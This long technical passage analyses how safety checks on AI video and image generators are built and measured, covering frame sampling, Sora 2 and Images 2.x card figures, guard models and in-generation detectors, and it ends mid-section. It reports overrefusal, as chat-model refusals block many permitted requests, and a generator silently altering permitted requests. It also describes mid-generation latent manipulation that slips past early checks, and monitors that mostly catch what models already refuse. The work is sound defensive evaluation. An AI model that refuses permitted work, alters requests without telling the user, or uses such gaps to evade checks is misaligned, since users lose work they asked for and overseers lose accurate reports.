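The simplest rule blocks a video if any sampled frame scores above the threshold. Zhao and colleagues propose this rule, with the option of sending the video to manual review instead of blocking it. The rule is the most likely to catch a brief violation, but each additional frame sampled increases the chance of blocking a benign video.

Suppose a team checks 40 frames per video with a classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of benign frames. If its errors are independent, the share of benign videos that it wrongly flags is

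1 − 0.995^40 = 18.2%

A false-positive rate that looks excellent for images would then block almost one harmless video in five.

The real share is usually lower, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing. A classifier that mistakes the jam on a toddler's face for blood will probably make the same mistake half a second later, so the errors are concentrated in fewer videos. If the 40 frames come from four shots and the classifier treats every frame in a shot alike, there are only four independent chances of a mistake, and the share falls to 1 − 0.995^4, or about 2%. If the errors overlap completely, it is 0.5%.

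The same correlation makes dense sampling less useful for catching violations. If a classifier recognised 80% of violating frames and its errors were independent, checking three frames that show a wound would catch it 99.2% of the time. But if the lighting hides the wound in one frame, it probably hides it in the next two, so recall may stay close to 80%.

Averaging the scores would reduce false alarms, but it would also hide brief violations. If one frame scores 0.95 and the other 39 score 0.05, the average is about 0.07. A compromise is to block a video only when two consecutive frames are flagged. If errors are independent, this reduces wrongful blocks in the 40-frame example from 18.2% to about 0.1%. The frames must then be close enough together for a short violation to appear in two of them. Catching a half-second violation requires one frame every quarter-second, or 60 frames for a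 15-second clip. The team could instead sample sparsely, then check more frames around any that look suspicious. This saves computing but misses violations that fall between the original samples.

Because nobody can calculate the correlation in advance, the team should set its threshold using whole videos. It can run the check on several thousand benign videos, record the highest frame score in each, and choose a threshold that few of those scores exceed. To measure recall, it then needs a separate set of violating videos, including some with very short violations.

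### Speech, sound and writing

A video of a man talking at a desk may be objectionable only for what he says. Speech is usually checked by transcribing it and running a text classifier on the transcript. This covers slurs, threats and instructions, but a transcript loses the tone of voice, and it omits screams, gunshots and sexual sounds unless the transcription software labels them. The meaning of words can also depend on the picture. "Go on, do it" is encouragement when the video shows a child on a diving board and incitement when it shows a man on the edge of a roof, so the guard needs the transcript and the frames together.

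On-screen text needs a separate check because guard models often work on shrunken frames. Shrinking a frame from 1,280 to 384 pixels wide reduces a 20-pixel-wide letter to 6 pixels, which may be too small to read. Zhao and colleagues suggest text recognition as an optional part of their output check, to find unsafe or private text. Text recognition should run on the full-size frames, and its results should be combined across frames, since a video can show a threat or a home address one word at a time.

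### Sora 2's checks at launch

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, which also produced speech and sound effects, had one of the better documented sets of checks. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the checks in place when Sora 2 launched on September 30, 2025. Classifiers examined each prompt and blocked generation if it broke the policy. After Sora 2 generated a video, OpenAI scanned its frames, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. Classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning monitor trained to apply OpenAI's content policies could then block the video.

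The scene description can capture an action that no single frame conveys, such as "a man pulls off a woman's headscarf". But any mistake in the description carries over to the check that relies on it. OpenAI doesn't list a separate check on sounds other than speech.

OpenAI varied the strictness by user and by audience:

- If OpenAI believed a user was under 18, it applied additional thresholds to that user's videos.
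- If a classifier detected a possible minor in an uploaded picture or video, it applied even tighter thresholds to anything generated from the upload.
- It limited Sora's public feed to videos that met its rules for under-18s, whatever the viewer's age.

A video could therefore be acceptable for an adult to generate privately but not to appear in the feed. A stricter threshold for the feed is sensible because the harm from a missed violation grows with the number of people who see it.

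OpenAI also avoided some difficult judgements by launching Sora 2 without video uploads and restricting uploaded pictures that showed photorealistic people. At launch, Sora 2 also blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through its likeness feature, and it ran extra classifiers for nudity, graphic violence and fraud on videos of those who had consented.

### What the Sora 2 figures measure

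To test the system, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts from red-teaming and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without refusals. It graded the resulting videos and then ran its production checks on them. The results at the output stage were:

| Category | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Adult sexual content showing a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
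| Extremism or hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Adult sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Banned political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Violence or gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |

The card describes not_unsafe as recall, so these figures would not be higher just because the generator rarely produced violations. On that reading, about 49 of every 1,000 violating videos in the violence category got through, compared with 3 of every 1,000 in the self-harm category.

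The self-harm checks also blocked the largest share of benign videos, 5.4%, while the checks for extremism and hate blocked 0.9%. OpenAI may have set a stricter threshold for self-harm because missing a harmful video could lead to a death. A stricter threshold alone can't explain the results for sexual content, because both measures were higher for videos with a real person's likeness. The extra classifiers may have helped, or those test videos may have been easier to judge.

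Using a model without refusals gave OpenAI enough violating videos to measure the output checks on their own. But the table doesn't show how often a hostile user of the live service would have succeeded, since the prompt check would have stopped some of these requests earlier. It also doesn't show recall on the violations the prompt check would have missed, which may be harder to spot. The benign videos probably came from adversarial prompts too, so the checks may have blocked a smaller share of ordinary harmless videos than the table shows.

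OpenAI doesn't report how many videos were in each category. It also gives no results for sexual content involving minors, the stricter thresholds for teenagers, or the audio check alone. OpenAI used findings from red-teaming to adjust its classifier thresholds, and the card doesn't make clear whether the test prompts were separate from the ones used for that adjustment. If they were the same, the scores are too high.

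### Sora's closure and Google's video models

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora had been using a significant amount of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. The app and website closed on April 26, and the interface that other companies used was due to close on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. If it closed on schedule, outsiders have had no way to test the system since. Sora may return, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

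The Sora 2 table therefore describes a discontinued service, and Google's safety documentation for its own video models contains nothing as specific. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), from May, lists automated and human evaluations, red-teaming by specialists and by software, and "advanced production filters". It gives no recall, false-positive rate or breakdown by category, so readers can't tell how well the filters worked.

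The card does disclose that Google restricted one feature of Gemini Omni Flash, the ability to change what a person says in an existing video, while it studied how to offer it safely. Such an edit could falsify a politician's real speech while leaving almost every frame unchanged, so a check that looked only for objectionable pictures would miss it.

Businesses that use Veo, another of Google's video generators, get some information about individual blocks. Google Cloud supplies support codes like those for its image filters, and returns fewer videos than the customer requested if it blocks some. A customer who requests 400 videos and receives 388 can work out that Google blocked 3%, but not how many of the 12 blocked videos violated policy. To estimate recall, the customer would need that number and would also have to label a sample of the 388 videos that got through.

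### Guard models built for video

SafeWatch, introduced in 2024, was an early guard model designed for video. It takes a written policy and concentrates its computation on the frames most relevant to that policy. Its developers also built a dataset of 2 million videos, mostly labelled by AI models, and released about 6% of it.

In May 2026, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SAFELENS*, used the public part of that dataset to train a faster system. They had found labelling errors in it, such as a video with unverified medical claims marked safe and another marked sexual although nothing in it was. To remove the harmful examples, they calculated how training on each video would affect the model's errors on a separate validation set:

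influence = gradient for the training video · gradient for the validation video

A gradient is a list of numbers showing how to adjust the model to reduce its error on one video. If two videos' gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on one video should also reduce the error on the other. The researchers kept a training video only if its average influence was positive on validation videos in its own category and not negative on the validation set as a whole. This left 48,337 videos, or 2.4% of the original 2 million.

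SafeLens checks video in two stages. First, it samples between 2 and 20 frames, at most one per second, and passes them with the policy through a small model that accepts images and text. A probe, a tiny classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, then gives a probability for each of six categories of harm and for "safe". If the highest probability is at least 0.9, SafeLens accepts the corresponding label. Otherwise, it moves to the second stage, where a captioning model describes each frame, and the main model uses the frames, captions and probabilities to write out its reasoning and reach a verdict.

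The fast stage takes about 0.04 seconds because the model doesn't generate any text. The slow stage takes about 5 seconds. Checking a test clip took 1.76 seconds on average, which implies that roughly a third of the clips needed the slow stage. Gemma 4, a much larger general-purpose model, averaged 9.52 seconds on the same hardware.

### How well SafeLens works

The main test used 535 AI-generated clips, averaging about six seconds long, that had not been used for training or for filtering the data. The table shows the percentage of clips in each category that each system labelled correctly.

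| Category | Clips | GPT-5.4 | SafeWatch | SafeLens, fast stage only | SafeLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 78 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| Abuse | 46 | 28.3 | 30.4 | 52.2 | 62.3 |
| Violence | 67 | 84.1 | 71.1 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Misinformation | 75 | 16.4 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 76.4 |
| Illegal activity | 26 | 52.6 | 23.1 | 73.1 | 70.5 |
| Extremism | 98 | 47.6 | 62.9 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| Safe | 145 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 79.5 |
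| Average of the categories | | 59.1 | 59.5 | 73.1 | 76.7 |

SafeLens had the highest average by a wide margin. Part of its lead over GPT-5.4 is probably because SafeLens had learned from the same dataset how the dataset's labellers separate abuse from violence or extremism. An answer counts as correct only if the system picks the right category, so labelling a violent clip "extremism" is an error even though a service would still block the clip. The scores for the harm categories may therefore understate how many violations each system would stop.

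Violence is a weak point for SafeLens, which scored lower than GPT-5.4, SafeWatch, and the small model it was built from, which had scored 80.1 before this training. One reason may be that the filtering removed about 80% of the violence examples, more than in any other category.

The "safe" row matters most to a service whose users mainly make harmless videos. SafeLens labeled 20.5% of the safe clips as harmful, compared with 9.2% for GPT-5.4. The test included only 145 safe clips, so SafeLens's true rate could be from about 15% to 28%, but even 15% would be far too high for blocking videos automatically.

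SafeWatch's dataset includes benign clips within its harm categories, so a system can raise its accuracy in a category by correctly passing them. Suppose the "violence" category contains 60 violent clips and 40 benign ones. A system that catches 30 of the violent clips and passes all the benign ones is right about 70 of the 100, so its accuracy is 70% although its recall is only 50%. Nahin and colleagues moved benign clips into a separate category, so their scores for violence and the other harms count only real violations.

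The slow stage helped less than its running time might suggest. It correctly labelled about 18 more misinformation clips and 5 more abuse clips, but mislabelled about 12 more safe clips. On the validation videos, raising the probability needed to skip the slow stage from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the average time from 0.41 to 1.7 seconds without improving accuracy.

The slow stage's written reasoning also relied heavily on the fast stage. Without the captions and the probe's probabilities, the slow stage averaged 69.7% on the test clips, below the 73.1% of the probe alone. Adding the captions raised its average to 71.3%, and with the probabilities too, it reached 76.7%. In one example, captions that identified a dance studio corrected a verdict that a clip of a woman dancing in a revealing dress was sexual content. In another, the model switched from "safe" to "misinformation" after receiving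 the probe's probabilities and cited them as a reason, so its explanation did not independently confirm the probe's answer.

SafeLens doesn't use the soundtrack, and its sampling limits what either stage can catch. At one frame per second, it has a 50% chance of sampling a half-second violation in a short clip. In a one-minute video, the 20-frame limit spaces the frames three seconds apart, and the chance drops to about 17%. A service that adopted SafeLens would still need to check the transcript, and to sample more frames wherever a brief violation could do serious harm.

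## Checking images while they are still being generated

Still images also take time to generate, and some services show unfinished versions while the user waits. If a preview shown after five seconds already contains a recognisable image of an undressed colleague, blocking the finished image at ten seconds is too late. A service that shows previews needs a way to check unfinished images or reveal less in them.

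### OpenAI's partial images

Developers using OpenAI's image models can request up to three partial images for each picture, though OpenAI's guide warns that fewer may arrive if the model finishes quickly. Each partial image adds 100 output tokens, which cost 0.3 cents at current prices. Complex prompts can take up to two minutes, so partial images let a user notice errors early, such as a cat where the prompt asked for a dog.

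According to OpenAI's technical reference page *Image Streaming*, partial images arrive as data ready to display. Each comes with details such as its size, format and place in the sequence, but no safety result.

OpenAI does not say whether it checks partial images. It says in the guide that it filters "all prompts and generated images", but does not specify in the streaming instructions or the section on moderation whether this includes unfinished ones. Its system cards describe a check on the final image.

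An outside developer could learn more about how OpenAI handles partial images by sending lawful prompts that the output check tends to block, such as the goth aerobics show from the developer forum. If partial images arrive before the block, OpenAI is not holding them back until the final check finishes, although it may have checked them separately. If, over dozens of attempts, partial images arrive for permitted pictures but never for blocked ones, OpenAI is probably checking them or holding them back.

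A user on OpenAI's developer forum described ChatGPT edits that stopped when they were 25%, 50% or 75% complete, and blamed moderation inside the generator. Another user called this speculation, saying that outsiders cannot know how the moderation works. The stops could have come from a check on partial images, or from a check on the finished image if the progress display lagged behind the generator. The post concerns an older model that had been available to developers for only about two weeks at the time.

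### Estimating the finished picture

To train a diffusion model, developers add known amounts of random noise to pictures and teach the model to predict that noise. Generation often takes 50 steps. At each step, the model predicts the remaining noise, guided by the prompt, and removes a little of it. Many models work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

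A safety check can use the same prediction to estimate the finished picture at any step, by removing all the predicted noise at once:

x̂0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε) / √ᾱ_t

Here x̂0 is the estimate of the finished picture or latent, x_t is the noisy version at step t, and ε is the model's prediction of the noise in x_t. The model's noise schedule sets the value of ᾱ_t for each step, from close to 0 when x_t is almost pure noise to close to 1 when the picture is nearly finished.

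Early estimates are poor because the formula multiplies any error in ε by √(1−ᾱ_t) / √ᾱ_t, which is 4.9 when ᾱ_t is 0.04 but 0.33 when ᾱ_t is 0.9. The same error therefore distorts the early estimate about 15 times as much as the late one.

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, decoded such estimates into pictures and scored them with ordinary image classifiers. They also used CLIP embeddings to measure how closely the estimates resembled the finished pictures. In all three versions of Stable Diffusion they tested, the similarity was above 0.90 with 15 of 50 steps left and above 0.95 with 10 left. Stable Diffusion 3 predicts a velocity instead of noise, so for that model they calculated the estimate by multiplying the velocity by the current noise level and subtracting the result from the noisy latent.

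None of this applies directly to autoregressive models, which build a picture token by token and have no noisy version of the whole for the formula to work on. OpenAI describes its image models before GPT Image 2 as producing image tokens first, with 1,056 tokens for a medium-quality square picture. If such a model worked from top to bottom, a check after 528 tokens might receive a sharp face and shoulders and nothing below them. The check could assess that half, but it could not reliably determine whether the person was wearing anything further down. A detector could instead use the model's internal numbers, but it would need its own training and tests. All the detectors described below were tested only on diffusion models.

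### Deciding from the predicted noise

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, give a small classifier the predicted noise instead of the estimate, at step 5 of 50. They tested this method, In-Generation Detection, mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and got similar results on versions 1.4 and 2.1. It averaged 92% accuracy across ordinary unsafe prompts and prompts disguised by attack software, compared with 65% for the best of seven prompt checks.

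That gap reflects the choice of thresholds as much as the quality of the detectors. OpenAI's moderation model, one of the seven, had an accuracy of only 62%, yet it gave a random unsafe prompt a higher score than a random harmless one 91% of the time. A better threshold would have made its accuracy much higher. In-Generation Detection scored the unsafe prompt higher 97% of the time, but when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the ordinary unsafe prompts, it wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones.

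The labels are a bigger problem, because the researchers counted every prompt from I2P, a collection of risky prompts, as unsafe and every caption from MSCOCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, as safe, regardless of the images that resulted. In a separate test with another version of Stable Diffusion, only 32% of the images from I2P prompts were unsafe. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to distinguish prompts written for image generators from captions of photographs. Its accuracy fell from 91% at step 5 to 81% at step 15 before recovering to 90% at step 50, whereas a detector that recognises the picture should improve as the picture becomes clearer.

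Stopping at step 5 would skip 90% of the denoising steps, but the researchers did not measure how much time their method saves or compare the method with a check on finished images.

### Looking for harmful concepts inside the model

The 32% figure comes from *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026). The paper first appeared in August 2025, the same month as In-Generation Detection. Wukong uses cross-attention, the part of the generator that links words in the prompt to regions of the picture. At step 10, it checks for regions that match seven harmful concepts, such as "violence" and "sexual", whether or not the prompt mentions them. A small classifier then gives a probability for each concept.

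Liu and colleagues labelled the images instead of the prompts. They generated ten images from each of 7,640 prompts, had an AI model label them, and checked about 10% by hand. About 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image, but only 54% of the images were unsafe. Many prompts therefore produced both safe and unsafe images, depending on the random starting noise, and a prompt check cannot tell which images will be unsafe.

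On Stable Diffusion XL, Wukong correctly classified 95% of the images in this dataset, 86% of those from I2P and 92% of those from a third set. The best prompt checks classified about 75% correctly on each. Wukong caught 81% of the unsafe images in I2P. Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that its accuracy is comparable to that of image filters, but they did not test any, explaining that filters need more computation.

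### One detector for several generators

In-Generation Detection and Wukong both depend on the internal workings of a particular generator. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a detector that several generators can share. A linear formula, fitted separately for each generator, turns the noisy latent into a 128-by-128-pixel sketch, and a filter removes the finest grain. One classifier then judges the sketches from every generator. The researchers trained it on nearly finished pictures first and gradually introduced noisier ones.

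FlowGuard was tested at step 20 of 50 on nine generators, using labels from people who had seen the finished images. F1 was 0.86 to 0.90 for the five generators whose images were in its training data and 0.74 to 0.88 for the other four. For two of those four, Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, recall was only about 65%. The published figures imply that FlowGuard wrongly flagged about 8% of the safe images from Stable Diffusion 3 and 27% of those from Qwen-Image.

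| | In-Generation Detection | Wukong | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Predicted noise | Regions matching harmful concepts | Rough sketch of the noisy picture |
| Decision | Step 5 of 50 | Step 10 of 50 | Step 20 of 50 |
| Generators tested | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Main result | 92% accuracy | 86% to 95% accuracy | F1 of 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Steps skipped after a block | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The results cannot be compared across columns because each team used different images and labels. The FlowGuard paper did not test the other two detectors.

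### How much computing an early check saves

Wukong reaches a decision in about 1.9 seconds, while checking the finished image takes more than 10 seconds, according to Liu and colleagues. Wukong saves time only on the images it stops. Every other image still goes through all 50 steps, and the classifier adds 0.12 seconds.

The timings in the Wukong paper imply that a full generation takes about 7.9 seconds and that each early stop saves about 6.1 seconds. Because the check itself takes time, Wukong reduces total computing only if it stops more than about 2% of all pictures. On a service where one picture in 1,000 is violating, it would have to stop many harmless pictures to reach 2%. The reason to use an early check on such a service would therefore have to be safety, or cutting short a burst of hostile requests.

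FlowGuard saves time mainly by producing a viewable sketch of the picture faster than the ordinary decoder can. The FlowGuard paper reports 0.2 seconds for the sketch and 8.1 seconds for the ordinary decoder. The difference may be much smaller in practice, since Liu and colleagues timed an ordinary decoder at 0.46 seconds on a less powerful graphics card.

### What to show the user

A service can handle previews in several ways. It can show nothing until the finished picture passes its check, blur previews heavily enough to hide most violations, or hold each preview until it passes a check. It can also show no previews, use an early check to stop some generations, and still check every finished picture.

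The figures in this example are invented. A picture takes 12 seconds, a preview is ready after 6, and each check takes 0.3 seconds, during which generation continues. Of 1,000 violating pictures, 800 are recognisable as violations in a sharp preview and 100 in a blurred one. The preview check flags 600 of the 800 and none of the pictures in which the violation has not appeared yet. The final check catches 95% of violating pictures. Each check wrongly flags 1% of benign pictures, and the errors are independent.

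| Option | First picture appears | Violations seen, per 1,000 | Benign pictures refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp preview, unchecked | 6.0 seconds | 810 | 1% |
| Blurred preview, unchecked | 6.0 seconds | 145 | 1% |
| Sharp preview, held until checked | 6.3 seconds | 240 | 1% |
| Nothing until the end | 12.3 seconds | 50 | 1% |
| Early stop and final check, no preview | 12.3 seconds | 20 | 2% |

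When the service holds previews for checking, 200 recognisable violations get past the preview check. The final check then misses 5% of the other 800, or 40, for a total of 240. A flag only hides the preview while generation continues, so a false alarm leaves the user without a preview for a few seconds. If a false alarm stops generation early, the user loses the picture, which is why the last row shows twice as many benign images refused. A team can therefore set a much lower threshold for hiding a preview than for stopping a generation.

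Checking and blurring together work better than either alone. If the service checks the sharp preview but shows users a blurred copy, and the check still catches 75% of the violations that survive blurring, users see about 74 violations per 1,000.

The figure of 20 for early stopping is optimistic, because the two checks may well miss the same pictures. If the early check stops only pictures that the final check would have caught, users still see 50.

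Showing users nothing until the picture is finished, rather than a checked sharp preview, prevents 190 violations per million pictures if one picture in 1,000 is violating. The 999,000 harmless pictures each appear six seconds later than their previews would have, so users wait nearly nine hours in total for each violation prevented. Most people would accept that delay to prevent sexual images of real people, but perhaps not to prevent mild gore. The service can also vary the choice by request, for example by turning off previews whenever someone uploads a photograph of a person.

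Companies that build on OpenAI's models can choose whether to show users partial images. If they set the number of partial images to zero, they receive only the finished picture. Otherwise, their own software can check or blur each partial image before showing it to users, which is prudent as long as OpenAI does not say whether it has checked them.

### Can an early check replace the final one?

The best argument for relying on an early check is that a picture's main content settles early in generation. Liu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step only, then switched to one about a dog on grass. The finished picture still contained blood. If one step can determine that much, a good detector at step 10 should catch many obvious violations.

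But later steps can make a picture unsafe too. Han and Lee started with harmless prompts, switched to sexual ones partway through and altered the latent to make the result worse. Even when they did this with only 15 of 50 steps left, 65% of the pictures from an unprotected generator came out unsafe. An early check would already have passed those pictures. Customers of an online service usually can't interfere with generation this way, but someone running an open model can.

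Small details may decide whether a picture breaks the policy, and a check during generation may miss them. FlowGuard shrinks a 1,024-pixel-wide picture to 128 pixels and then blurs it, which makes small writing even harder to read than in shrunken video frames. A face 100 pixels wide would shrink to about 12, far too small to distinguish a girl of 16 from a woman of 20. Even in a full-size estimate, the wording or the face may still be changing, and CLIP similarity could be high anyway because it measures overall content. None of the detector papers reports results for rendered text or apparent age.

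A service's existing image classifier is unreliable on partial pictures, because they are noisy and unlike anything in its training. On FlowGuard's partial pictures from step 20, the standard classifier Falconsai flagged every picture, safe or unsafe, while LlavaGuard flagged none of the unsafe pictures from two of the generators. The results for a third model, Qwen3-VL, are unreliable because they include 100% recall with 2% precision on a set that was half unsafe, which is arithmetically impossible. The Falconsai and LlavaGuard failures are still clear enough that a team should test any classifier on partial pictures, and set a separate threshold for each stage, before relying on it.

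FlowGuard was trained to check noisy images, but it is also more accurate later in generation. In one experiment, its F1 rose from 0.75 at the noisiest step tested to 0.95 at the end. In the invented example, dropping the final check and relying on the early one would let users see 400 of the 1,000 violations instead of 20.

Stopping early also removes the evidence the team needs to judge whether the block was correct. If a generation ends at step 10, nobody can see whether the finished picture would have shown a stabbing or a chef slicing beetroot. The team can finish a random sample of flagged generations without showing them to users, and have people label the results. It should not do this when the flag is for sexual content involving minors, because finishing the picture could create illegal material.

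## Evaluating the whole system across categories of harm

A violating image reaches the user only if every layer misses it, but any single layer can block a permitted request. A team therefore can't measure how often either error happens by testing one classifier at a time. It has to run the same prompts through the complete system and count both errors.

### What one more layer costs

OpenAI did this for 4o image generation in March 2025. In ChatGPT, the chat model can refuse a request before it calls the image generator. OpenAI scored the system on three sets of prompts, first with only the prompt and output checks and then with the chat model's refusals added:

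| Prompts | not_unsafe, checks only | not_unsafe, with refusals | not_overrefuse, checks only | not_overrefuse, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the red-team prompts, the chat model's refusals cut the share of unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the share of permitted requests refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. If the two measures cover equal numbers of requests, the chat model refused about five permitted requests for every violating image it prevented. That would be worthwhile only for a service that considers a violating image more than about five times as bad as a wrongful refusal. On the synthetic prompts, which OpenAI generated from its own policies, the chat model refused 11 or 12 permitted requests per violating image prevented.

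OpenAI took the similar scores on these two sets as a sign that its policies work consistently. On the real-world prompts, the system refused fewer than 1% of the permitted requests, but its not_unsafe score was the lowest of the three sets, and the chat model's refusals hardly changed either measure. Perhaps ordinary users' wording triggers the early layers less often than red-teamers' wording does.

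The real-world score implies an unsafe result about 7% of the time, which can hardly be the rate for ordinary traffic. OpenAI drew the prompts from across its safety categories and may have scored only those that should have been blocked, but it doesn't say how it selected the prompts or how many there were. All the prompts were text, so the score doesn't cover edits of uploaded photographs.

The results behind the averages differ widely between categories. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe results on the red-team prompts from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised wrongful refusals from 8.3% to 20.5% of permitted requests. For erotic content, unsafe results fell only from 2.9% to 2.1%, and wrongful refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%.

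OpenAI reports a not_unsafe score of 0.999 for instructions for illicit activities, based on 25 red-team examples. A simple proportion of 25 examples could be 0.96 or 1 but not 0.999, so OpenAI may have averaged several runs. Even a perfect result on 25 examples would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

### Where two checks miss the same images

OpenAI's card for Images 2.0, from April 2026, makes it possible to see how two layers work together. In instant mode, the generator produced 3,112 images from prompts designed to break the policy. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and by consensus 685 of them were violating. OpenAI then checked which of the 685 each layer would have stopped. The published totals give this breakdown:

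| | Prompt check flags it | Prompt check misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image check catches it** | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| **Image check misses it** | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| **Total** | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The image check caught 598, and the prompt check caught another 60 that the image check missed. The remaining 27 would have reached the user.

If the two checks made their mistakes independently, both would miss about 20 of the 685 images on average (685 × (87 / 685) × (156 / 685)). Both actually missed 27, which is modest evidence that their errors are somewhat correlated. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 20.

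The live output check sees only the images whose prompts got through, so its recall should be measured on those images. The table shows that it caught 129 of the 156 violating images in that group, or 83%, compared with 87% of all the violating images.

A team considering a third check should test it on the 27 images that both existing checks missed. Even a classifier that catches 90% of all violations would catch no additional ones if it missed the same 27.

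Evidence from text models suggests that this kind of redundancy is common. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares the harmful requests that a language model refused with those it answered. In all eight categories of harm, four text guards, taken together, caught refused requests at 1.13 to 1.88 times the rate of answered ones. For Llama Guard 3, the ratio for violence and weapons was 17. A guard's recall on all harmful requests can therefore greatly overstate what it adds to a model that already refuses the obvious ones.

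### How 96.1% and 99.1% describe the same system

OpenAI gives two headline results for instant mode. Combined recall is 658 / 685, or 96.1%, and "safe output" is 3,085 / 3,112, or 99.1%. Both count the same 27 failures, but recall divides by the violating images and safe output divides by all the images. The two are linked:

safe output = 1 − (share of images that are violating × share of violating images missed)

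For instant mode, safe output is 1 − (0.220 × 0.039), or 99.1%. Without checks, it would still have been 78%, because the generator made a permitted picture from most of the hostile prompts.

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons about the request before it draws. Its results look worse on one measure and the same on the other:

| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
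| Violating | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Shown to the user | 27 | 58 |
| Safe output | 99.1% | 99.2% |

OpenAI trained thinking mode to answer hostile requests with safe images, so it produces far fewer violating ones. The remaining violations are probably less obvious, which would explain why both checks catch a smaller share of them. The prompt check's recall fell the most, which would fit with the model having already handled the most plainly worded requests safely.

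In thinking mode, both checks would have missed about 56 of the same images if their errors were independent, and they actually missed 58. Their errors therefore overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict, unlike in instant mode. The comparison is imperfect because some of the 464 images are near-repeats. OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once to collect enough violations.

The two modes are about equally safe against a hostile user making one attempt, but if the checks failed, instant mode would show violating images for 22% of these prompts and thinking mode for 7%. However, a generator that changes requests without telling the user may also change permitted ones. For example, a novelist might ask for a murder scene and get a man asleep on a sofa. Counts of refusals and blocks would not include this failure, because the novelist still received a picture.

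### Images 2.5 by category

The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 is the most detailed recent account of how such a system performs in each category. OpenAI tested both versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, and reran Images 2.0 for comparison. The first two columns of results show how often Sunburst made a safe image and how often the system blocked the attempt. The last three show how often each model's violating images would have reached the user.

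| Category | Prompts (inferred) | Sunburst, safe image | Sunburst, blocked | Sunburst, unsafe shown | Flare, unsafe shown | Images 2.0, unsafe shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 555 | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 39 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0% | 0% | 2.56% |
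| Self-harm | 265 | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 282 | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 118 | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 245 | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 914 | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 3,112 | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts, but it can be worked out from the percentages. For extremism, 2.56% is 1/39, and the other percentages in that row are also multiples of 1/39. The overall figures fit 3,112 prompts, the same number as in the April test, of which 34 led to an unsafe image with Sunburst, 44 with Flare and 51 with Images 2.0.

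The results for sexual content and wrongdoing show why the "unsafe shown" column should be read alongside the others. Sunburst produced a safe image for about a tenth of the sexual prompts, so preventing violations depended almost entirely on the checks, which let through one violation in 193 attempts. For wrongdoing, Sunburst made a safe image 87% of the time, but the checks let through 7 of the other 32 attempts. If every block stopped a violating image, recall was about 99% for sexual content and 78% for wrongdoing.

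Images that aid wrongdoing may be harder to catch because they often look ordinary. A forged receipt contains nothing that a check for blood or nudity would detect. On FVH-Bench, which covers images that are harmful because of what they help someone do, Zhu and colleagues found that eleven generators refused only 2.45% of requests. GPT-5.4, given a general safety policy, flagged 62.6% of the harmful images and none of the benign ones.

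Neither version of Images 2.5 showed an unsafe image for any of the 39 extremism prompts. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to about 9%, because a system that fails 9% of the time would still pass all 39 about once in 40 tests. For Sunburst on wrongdoing prompts, the interval runs from about 1.4% to 5.8%.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

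The fall from 51 unsafe images with Images 2.0 to 34 with Sunburst looks like an improvement of a third. To find out whether chance could explain it, OpenAI used McNemar's test, which is designed for two systems that have faced the same prompts. Prompts on which both models succeeded, or both failed, say nothing about which is better, so the test ignores them. It counts only the prompts on which the outcomes differed:

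- b is the number of prompts on which only the old model showed an unsafe image.
- c is the number on which only the new model did.

If the models are equally safe, each of these prompts is equally likely to fall in either group. The exact test calculates how often b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did.

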